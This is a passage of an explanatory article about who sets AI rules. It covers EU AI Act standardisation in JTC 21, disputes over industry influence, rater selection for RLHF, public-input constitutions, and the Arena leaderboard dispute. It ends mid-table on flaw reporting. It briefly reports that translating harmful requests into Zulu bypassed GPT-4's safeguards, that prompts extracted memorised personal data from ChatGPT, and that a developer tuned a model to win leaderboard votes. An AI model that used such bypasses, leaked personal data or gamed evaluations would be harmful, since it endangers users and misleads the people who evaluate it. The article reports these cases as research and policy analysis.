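JTC 21's main task is to write harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests to support an EU law. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements and left the details to standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC bring together national bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can do |
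|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Four EU-funded interest groups give their views |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups, by consensus | Join through a national standards body or a recognised organisation |
| Public enquiry | JTC 21 considers comments on the draft | Send comments through a national body |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Try to persuade a national committee |
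| Assessment | The Commission | No formal role |
| Citation | The Commission | Ask a government or the European Parliament to object |

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and replaced that request in 2025 with one that matched the final Act. In a reply to an official inquiry, the Commission says that seven of its officials observe JTC 21, where they explain the law but don't draft standards or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked every draft. One item on their checklist was whether other people could repeat the tests that a standard describes. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

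If the Commission approves a finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A product that meets the cited standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company may prove compliance another way, but that is more work and less certain, so most companies will probably follow the standard. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance. As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

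### How much bias is acceptable?

Older harmonised standards covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire. According to the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, the AI Act is the first law to use such standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes this observation and explains why it worries critics. A laboratory can time how long a toy burns, but it cannot measure how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable. Yet the Act requires the risks that remain in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", a word that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has criticised as ambiguous.

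If a standard for hiring software required makers only to compare the scores of men and women and of different age groups, a program that marked down deaf applicants for unusual speech in video interviews could pass every test. Its maker would have the presumption of conformity, so a deaf applicant who used the Act's new right to complain would start at a disadvantage. The applicant's problem would not count as a defect under this reference standard because nobody on the committee had thought to list deaf people.

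The committee could add more groups to the list, but that would not make outcomes easier to enforce. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the investigation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on the process a company follows, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a company could meet every requirement and the harm might still be there.

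### Who speaks for a country?

The national bodies vote on the final text, and each decides its position in a national committee that mirrors JTC 21. Organisations usually pay a membership fee to join. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the French committee's members came from industry, 18% were academics and researchers, and 4% came from civil society. In Britain, which still takes part despite having left the EU, two of the committee's 89 members came from civil society. The Dutch committee included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

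A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points, which looked like a consensus until the expert realised they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen a company's expert from one country defend a comment by the same company's expert from another.

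Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation has to present the position its national committee agreed on, so a Microsoft employee in that role can't simply vote for Microsoft, but may well have helped shape the position at home. An official in one national committee said about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote anything.

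### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count JTC 21's members by searching LinkedIn, where many of them advertise their role, and a few other online sources. It found 143 people, 55% of whom worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society organisations.

The Commission prefers a questionnaire that a group within JTC 21 launched in March 2025. The Commission told the inquiry that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

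| | Campaigners' count | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| People counted | 143, mostly from LinkedIn | The Commission gave no number |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Less than half, by implication |
| Academics | 16%, including think tanks | No separate figure |
| Civil society | 9% | No separate figure |
| Coverage | At most about 70% of the committee | The Commission gave no response rate |

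The Commission had told the campaigners that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, so their LinkedIn search missed at least 57. If the total was exactly 200, the share working for companies or consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (78 experts, if none of the missing ones did) to 67.5% (135, if all of them did), so the count doesn't show whether they made up a majority.

Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to list their role online. That seems optimistic, because a consultant has a commercial reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a civil servant has less to gain.

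The questionnaire could be skewed in the opposite direction. Suppose 120 of 200 experts come from companies and consultancies, and 30% of them reply, while 60% of the other 80 do. The survey would then include 36 people from the business side and 48 others, so the others would make up 57% of respondents but only 40% of the committee. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more likely to answer a survey about it, but nobody can tell without a response rate.

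The categories may explain even more of the disagreement. The campaigners' four groups add up to 114, which leaves 29 people in other categories. If all 29 are counted with the academics and civil society, the non-business side has 65 of the 143 members, or 45%. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as "independents", that side would have had 72 members and a narrow majority, with no change in who sat on the committee. The Commission has not explained how the questionnaire treated consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

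The Commission's statements also changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged to the campaigners that industry still made up the majority of participants. It may have changed its mind because of the questionnaire, or the committee may have changed. In the same reply, it wrote that far more civil society bodies were taking part than in standards for other product safety laws (European Commission, 2025), which is probably true and doesn't conflict with either count. The questionnaire's results are on an online platform that requires a login. Publishing them, with the number of replies and the definitions, would clear up most of this.

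### An equal headcount and unequal hours

Even a perfect count of members would be a poor measure of influence, because some members can give the committee much more time than others. If 50 experts from industry each spent ten hours a week on standards and 50 other experts each spent two, industry would supply half the experts but 500 of the 600 hours, or 83%.

Those hours matter most at the start of drafting. Shrishak said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first version. Everyone else then has to argue for changes. Newcomers may also have to wait to see the draft, and one person from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

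Confidentiality makes it harder to see who is behind an argument. The European Commission says the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. Under the code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identities or employers. Rules like these let people speak freely and change their minds, which can help a committee agree. But they also prevent groups such as a deaf people's association from finding out whether anyone argued for their members, or who argued against them.

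Civil society and small businesses hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the main standards for the Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, which it and Small Business Standards got JTC 21 to create in January 2023. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that industry representatives who lead groups have a lot of power, so it should presumably say the same about these leaders.

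### Four grants

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be left out of standards work. On average, ANEC gets €1.37 million a year, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million a year under a different kind of grant. The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover every subject they work on, including AI. ECOS appears mostly to monitor the AI standards without taking a direct part in the work.

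None of the four has a vote. The Commission says EU funding mostly covers their costs, but concedes in the same reply that long procedures and the expense of taking part still hold them back. At a March 2026 hearing summarised by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, an ETUC adviser objected that standards bodies' fees keep out non-commercial groups (EESC (2026)). CEN and CENELEC (2025) put more weight on ignorance of the system, which they call one of the biggest barriers. Both are probably right about different organisations, since fees can deter only those that already know JTC 21 exists.

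### Why companies are in the room

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning a law into technical requirements takes detailed knowledge of how the products work. Companies are also the main users of the standards. A committee without them might require a test that no one can run, or one that only the largest companies can afford, as some researchers feared would happen with the American oximeter rules.

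Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude anyone who works for a maker of AI systems. Though that is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest, it is a weak argument against disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer could contribute the same knowledge with her employer listed next to her name.

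The argument from expertise is also stronger for some questions than for others. An engineer at a company that makes hiring software knows how to measure the software's error rate, but she has no special authority on how high that rate can be before it is unfair to applicants. Her employer has a financial interest in the answer.

### What "risk" means in Geneva

JTC 21 could draw on the work of SC 42, a parallel committee that writes international AI standards under two Geneva-based bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO also sets the oximeter standard. European standards bodies have agreements that give priority to international standards where these meet European needs. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are adopted directly from international ones. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ones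 from ISO and IEC.

Businesses have a reasonable case for keeping the two close, because a company that sells the same software in Germany and Japan would rather test it once. At the March hearing, BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, warned that breaking the link would fragment the global market.

But industry is stronger at the international level, according to people who have sat on both committees. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked, an executive from Huawei chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The most recent breakdown it could find of participants in ISO's work was from 2004. The four EU-funded bodies have no automatic right to attend, and following both committees would roughly double their work.

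ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation should manage its AI, was a point of conflict between the two committees' standards. A Microsoft employee had edited it for SC 42 and was also the editor for the corresponding work in JTC 21. One expert who sat on both committees described a big push from the United States and large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

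ISO's definition of risk was a problem because it covers risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a company's screening software wrongly rejects 500 applicants a year. If ten of them sue and each case costs €20,000, the company loses €200,000. If a repair would cost €1 million, a manager who counts only the risk to the company, and so ignores the 490 applicants who don't sue, could reasonably leave the software alone.

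JTC 21's members eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where they had to. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act.

This is the closest thing to a documented case of public-interest objections changing an AI standard. The expert who sat on both committees said nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21 in connection with a law. Civil society members say they have made a difference in the working groups, and some of them may have led the challenge. But Hallensleben and the Commission also objected to the standard, and because the minutes are confidential, outsiders can't trace the change to any one comment. The Act may have been the main reason for the change, because it gave all the participants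 a legal text to cite.

People in poorer countries have even fewer ways to take part. In SC 42, each country that joins as a full member has one vote, so Kenya's vote would count as much as the United States'. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a national standards body with a small budget will struggle to send experts to all of them. Kenya can't vote in JTC 21, because only European countries belong to it. European campaigners who want JTC 21 to move away from ISO have good reasons, but the result would be a standard that companies may apply worldwide even though no African or South Asian country could vote on it.

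### Late standards and a shortcut

The Commission had wanted the AI standards in 2025, but that timetable was never realistic for a subject this new. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average. Six years from the Commission's first request would be May 2029, so the usual pace could explain the delay. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the European work because they preferred to keep it at ISO, but none offered proof.

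In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to catch up. A standard could be published without a separate formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the public enquiry stage. CEN and CENELEC also gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee, to finish before the working groups saw them again.

These measures disadvantage anyone who was already struggling to take part. Without a separate formal vote, national committees lose a second chance to reject a text after seeing how JTC 21 dealt with the comments. Choosing people who are already active favours those whose employers pay for their time. ANEC supports timely standards but says that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

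However, delaying the standards also harms people, because the duties they support are delayed too, and those whom high-risk systems treat unfairly have to wait for protection. The Commission can write its own replacement rules, called common specifications, but in February 2026 it said it wasn't planning to and was considering guidance instead.

### The Ombudsman finds no maladministration

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions. She has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so the complaint was about the Commission. The group argued that the Commission should make the two bodies disclose who their experts work for, publish minutes and ensure a better balance of interests.

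Two court rulings supported the complaint. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, although private bodies write them, and that the Commission must monitor their drafting in detail. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest in reading such standards can override the standards bodies' copyright. The Commission answered that a standard becomes law only when the Commission cites it. It argued that drafts and minutes are ordinary private documents until then, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of bodies that make money by selling standards.

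On that reasoning, people get a right to read the rules once it is too late to influence them. The public enquiry partly fills the gap, since anyone can comment on a draft, but it doesn't show who proposed what. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the court had never decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked her staff to meet the Commission about it.

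The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

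The decision clears the Commission of breaching its administrative duties, but it doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced or resolve the dispute over the two headcounts. The campaigners still gained from the inquiry, which made the Commission explain in writing how it checks the standards, reveal the questionnaire's existence and headline result, and state how much it pays each of the four groups.

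By then, the Commission had proposed new rules that would partly meet the campaigners' demands. The October 2026 proposal would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, add transparency requirements and guarantee free access to standards that support EU law. It would also cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business groups welcomed the aims but asked for stronger representation of small firms. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on the text, so it is unlikely to help anyone who wants a say in the first AI standards.

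### A code for general-purpose models

The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU took the faster route of a voluntary code of practice. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act until standards exist.

Independent experts led the drafting, including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. But companies that make the models also got their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the companies would do most of the work, though its investigation discussed only the first draft, from November 2024.

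That prediction went too far, because the chairs wrote the code, not the companies. Companies would have had less to object to in rules they had written themselves. But when the final code came out in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, complaining that it went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The main developers still had an advantage that no other participant shared. A voluntary code achieves little if they reject it, so the chairs had a strong reason to find out what they would accept. A patients' group or a trade union could also threaten to leave, but the code would have worked just as well without its signature.

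## Whose judgements define good behaviour for a language model?

The EU's code covers how developers should document their models and manage serious risks, but it doesn't specify how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion or how blunt it should be about a bad poem. For that, developers rely on several reference standards, each supplied by different people.

| Reference standard | Who makes the judgements | Who decides how they count |
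|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | Hired raters, and users who press feedback buttons | The developer |
| Written rules | The developer's staff, a few outside reviewers and occasionally the public | The developer |
| Leaderboards | Anyone who votes on the leaderboard's website | The operator, and developers who choose which version to enter |

### Forty raters and a screening test

The best-documented hired raters worked on InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in March 2022, eight months before it launched ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. They wrote sample answers and, for each request, ranked four to nine of the model's answers. Their rankings covered about 33,000 requests in the training set, an average of roughly 800 per rater.

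OpenAI chose these people partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked some answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers' own choices. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who disagree with the researchers.

Nineteen of the raters answered a demographic survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%, while seven other countries apparently had one respondent each. Three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Although most of these raters were not American, an American company selected them and wrote their instructions. It told them to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, so an answer preferred in training could be rated lower in the tests.

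Two raters comparing the same answers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had divided the raters in the same proportion, the split would have been about 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Raters on a second team, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%) and also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor. The screening therefore probably didn't cause the agreement, though both teams came from the same two suppliers.

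Developers disclose less about their raters now. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI write that reward models learn from millions of human judgements and can pick up unintended biases from them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions workers hired through data platforms and a commitment to fair pay, but not how many workers there are or where they live. No leading developer appears to have published a table of raters' nationalities for a current model. Developers also use AI models to rate answers according to written rules, which gives the people who write the rules more influence.

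### Seventy against thirty

Developers usually turn comparisons into a reward signal with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors. It gives each answer a score, r, and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the formula fits when r_A − r_B = ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Training then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the earlier model gave A and B equally often and training worked perfectly, the odds of getting A rather than B would become (70/30)^(1/β) to one, where β is the strength of the penalty.

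| β | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.02, OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT | Practically always |

Real training only approaches this ideal, but almost every user still gets A, even though 30 per cent of the raters wanted B.

How much this matters depends on who the thirty are. The reward difference is 0.85 both when every rater is torn and picks A seven times in ten, and when seventy people always choose A and thirty members of one religious minority always choose B. In the second case, the model keeps giving the minority an answer they reject, but we can't tell this from the score.

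A simple comparison also discards how strongly people feel. Suppose the same raters had scored both answers out of 100.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 raters in the majority | 60 | 55 |
| 30 raters in the minority | 10 | 70 |
| Average | 45 | 59.5 |

A wins the vote by 70 to 30, even though the majority barely prefers it and B has the higher average rating. Averages can also mislead, because two people with the same opinion may rate it differently, one giving 60 and the other 80.

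Some methods can recover part of what pooling loses. MaxMin-RLHF, published in 2024, infers groups of raters from their patterns of disagreement, trains a separate reward model for each, and trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. In the example it would choose B, because B's lowest group rating is 55 rather than 10. However, a tiny group with extreme tastes could decide the answer for everyone. A developer can also give different users different answers. This works better for tone than for factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Neither method helps if the developer didn't record which rater made which choice, or never asked anyone from a particular group.

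### What changes when other people choose

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues measured how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and US censuses. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

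Because each rating was linked to the rater's profile, Kirk and her colleagues could see how the ranking of models changed when they counted only some people's ratings. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places when they counted only ratings from participants in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa. Participants in these regions also asked about different things, which may explain some of these shifts. Even random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

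The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew people at random from the American sample, let them pick their favourite model, and calculated how the rest of the population would have rated it. Groups of a hundred men tended to choose a worse model for the population than groups of a hundred representative people did. Groups of a hundred white people seemed to choose a slightly better one on average, but it left non-white people worse off.

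No model was the favourite of most participants. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Participants also disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their values. Their ratings averaged 54 out of 100 and spread widely in both directions.

The models are long out of date, so their rankings no longer matter, but there is little reason to think people have started to agree. PRISM probably understates the disagreement, since its participants all spoke English and did paid online tasks, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

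### Safe in English

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. A model trained and tested mostly in one language can pass its safety tests and still fail people who use another. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach gave 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It helped with fewer than 1% of them in English, but with 53% when they were translated into Zulu using Google Translate.

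OpenAI has replaced that model many times, but the problem hasn't gone away entirely. In 2025 a network of government AI safety institutes ran the same tests on two openly available models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers both varied by language. A good score in Telugu may therefore partly reflect inaccurate grading.

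A translated English test keeps its writers' idea of what is harmful. If they didn't think of caste-based insults, a Telugu translation won't test for them. Finding such gaps requires people who speak the language and know the place, and they need a way to add questions as well as answer them.

### Asking a thousand people

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked about a thousand members of the public how their models should behave.

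| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where participants lived | United States | 19 countries, about a third in the US |
| What they did | Voted on rules and proposed new ones | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained why |
| Known changes | One principle added for Claude 3 | Clearer wording on political content, among others |
| Left out | Rules without enough agreement | Personalised political messages; erotica, for now |
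| Who made the final decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, sought a sample of participants roughly representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool that sorts people into groups by how they vote (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). This makes it possible to find rules that opposing groups both support. The participants proposed more than 1,000 statements.

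*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on rules drawn from public input with one trained on rules Anthropic had written. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other across nine social categories and was about as capable in language and mathematics.

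That model was an experiment, but in March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. The change was small, but it can be traced to a process that let people add a rule the company hadn't thought of.

OpenAI's participants had less freedom to do that. In the exercise described in *Collective alignment* (August 2025), they did not read the Model Spec. They ranked answers to requests that OpenAI had chosen, on subjects where reasonable people differ. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI looked for places where the two rankings differed. OpenAI had already used smaller pilot studies, with about 1,000 people, to inform some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025).

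They agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI concedes that the ranking model had learned from human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's digest of the project, lists some of the results. One change clarified that the model may write political material for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted material tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target individual voters on a huge scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

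OpenAI's internal reviewers made these decisions, and the company did not show participants the final wording. Participants therefore couldn't object if OpenAI had misunderstood their answers.

### Fifteen criteria or four

OpenAI later published more of what the participants had said in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which includes about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. Participants had rated criteria supplied by OpenAI and could write their own. Some criteria for the same request contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request.

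One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion called for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, and another ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version omits both. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

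Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version favours the dominant views of the people they surveyed. The full version also gives popular concerns more weight, because OpenAI multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by sixteen people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Criteria that people wrote in were rated only by their writers, because nobody else saw them.

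In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's overall ranking, and the short version 76%. Dropping the minority's criteria did not reduce accuracy on this measure, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to keep them.

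### Who holds the pen?

Anthropic's current rules for Claude are in a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists its authors as Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing. The document also thanks fifteen outside reviewers, two of whom were Catholic clergy (Willison, 2026). Anthropic chose the reviewers, and nothing suggests that the public voted on any of the text.

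At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and dozens have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and consultations.

Anthropic says in *Claude’s new constitution* that publishing the document helps people tell intended behaviour from unintended and give useful feedback. Anyone can write to either company, but neither appears to have promised to answer proposals or explain why it rejected them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests a modest check on amendments, in which Anthropic would always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model and say publicly if it overruled either. That would make amendments more transparent, but Anthropic would still be consulting an employee and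 its own product.

An outsider can also base a complaint more easily on OpenAI's document than on Anthropic's. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, observes that Anthropic relies heavily on giving Claude a good personality and much less on explicit policies. He values both. OpenAI aims for rules precise enough that two readers would agree whether an answer breaks them. A user can quote such a rule in a complaint, but it is much harder to prove that an answer was not what a wise and caring person would write.

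Anthropic's approach also has an advantage, because no list of rules covers every situation, as OpenAI accepts. But the approach leaves more to training, as *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* points out. Because the constitution is often deliberately vague, the paper asks Anthropic to explain how it trains Claude on it.

### The leaderboard dispute

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, started in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores, and developers, journalists and academics cite the resulting ranking. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

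In April 2025 Meta entered LMArena's contests with a version of its Llama 4 model that it had customised to appeal to voters. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and added the version of the model that developers could download.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. Cohere had complained to the organisers in November 2024 that its model appeared in too few contests, and the organisers published a fuller policy the next month. The complainants believe they were partly responsible for the new policy, but they kept seeing unequal treatment, so they analysed 2 million contests.

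They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download. These shares matter because developers can train on the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this.

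| | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share | 29.7%, plus 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% |
| Private testing | A few developers got preferential access | Any developer can test as many versions as capacity allows |
| Gain from testing many versions | About 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then shrinking |
| Value of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard doubles | An AI model judges ArenaHard, so this proves nothing about human votes |

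The first disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the two figures on the left add up to 38.6%. LMArena has a good argument on the third. Its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulation's result depended on how much random variation the researchers assumed. If a version leads only because of lucky votes, new votes will bring it back down.

But a developer that tests 27 versions also learns what voters like, and that advantage doesn't fade. LMArena first answered that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases. Willison was disappointed because this skipped over an important point in the paper, that the developer can test many versions and release the one that scored best.

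LMArena argued in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is depends partly on who those people are, because a developer that optimises for Arena optimises for what its visitors want. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and to Chatbot Arena's data, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM and some open models did better. PRISM's participants talked more about values and controversy, while Arena's visitors brought more programming and other practical tasks.

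The criticism led LMArena to change its site. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had stopped appearing in contests, though only 47 were listed as retired. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena has publicly listed retired models since June 2025. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

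Arena did not accept the two recommendations that would have restricted developers most. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy still lets developers test multiple versions, limited only by Arena's capacity, and still sends them the private results. The large developers lost some secrecy but kept the advantage of being able to choose among the versions they test.

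### Should the company overrule the crowd?

OpenAI says it may refuse popular proposals because participants judged only one answer at a time. A message written to persuade a particular voter may look like ordinary help, but ten million such messages could distort an election, and the people receiving them had no say in the survey. People's preferences can also work against them. Kirk and colleagues note that some users want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before its release also seemed to like it.

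This argument is strong when it concerns consequences that a participant can't see. It is weaker when the disagreement is about values, such as whether an answer on polygyny should include religious context, because OpenAI's staff have no special expertise in what a Senegalese reader should want. A company also has its own interests. Erotica might attract subscribers and political scandals might attract regulators, so an internal review may consider factors other than the public good.

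Critics can also favour alternatives to simple majority rule. Huang and her co-authors start from the view that developers should not decide alone, and their method looked for rules that opposing groups could accept. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes another approach, funded by OpenAI and tried with 500 Americans. Participants judged which values were wiser in a given situation, such as when a user wants advice about an abortion, so a value that few people started with could still rank above more common ones.

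Kirk and colleagues write that participation only works if people are heard as well as asked. Participants in OpenAI's consultation could not overturn a refusal. But OpenAI published two of its refusals with reasons, so someone who wanted tailored political messages can at least dispute OpenAI's reason.

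## Where can outsiders report a dangerous flaw, and is it acted on?

Someone who discovers that a chatbot gives out strangers' phone numbers needs to reach an engineer quickly and can't wait for a public consultation, which runs on the developer's schedule. Outsiders usually alert developers by sending a flaw report, which documents how a model behaves dangerously or wrongly. Software companies have handled similar reports for decades, and AI developers have copied parts of their system. These developers now pay for reports of some flaws, mostly ones that a skilled attacker could exploit. Someone who was harmed by a model but can't reproduce its behaviour on demand will often find no programme suited to their report.

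### Ninety days' notice

In July 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT could reproduce passages of its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days, a common deadline in computer security, before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023).

ChatGPT later began refusing the requests that had exposed the data, but the researchers pointed out that blocking one method leaves the memorised text inside the model. The fix therefore only partly protected the people whose details were in that text, and most of them probably never knew they needed protection.

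The researchers had to borrow the deadline because AI has no settled rules of its own.

| | Software vulnerability | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
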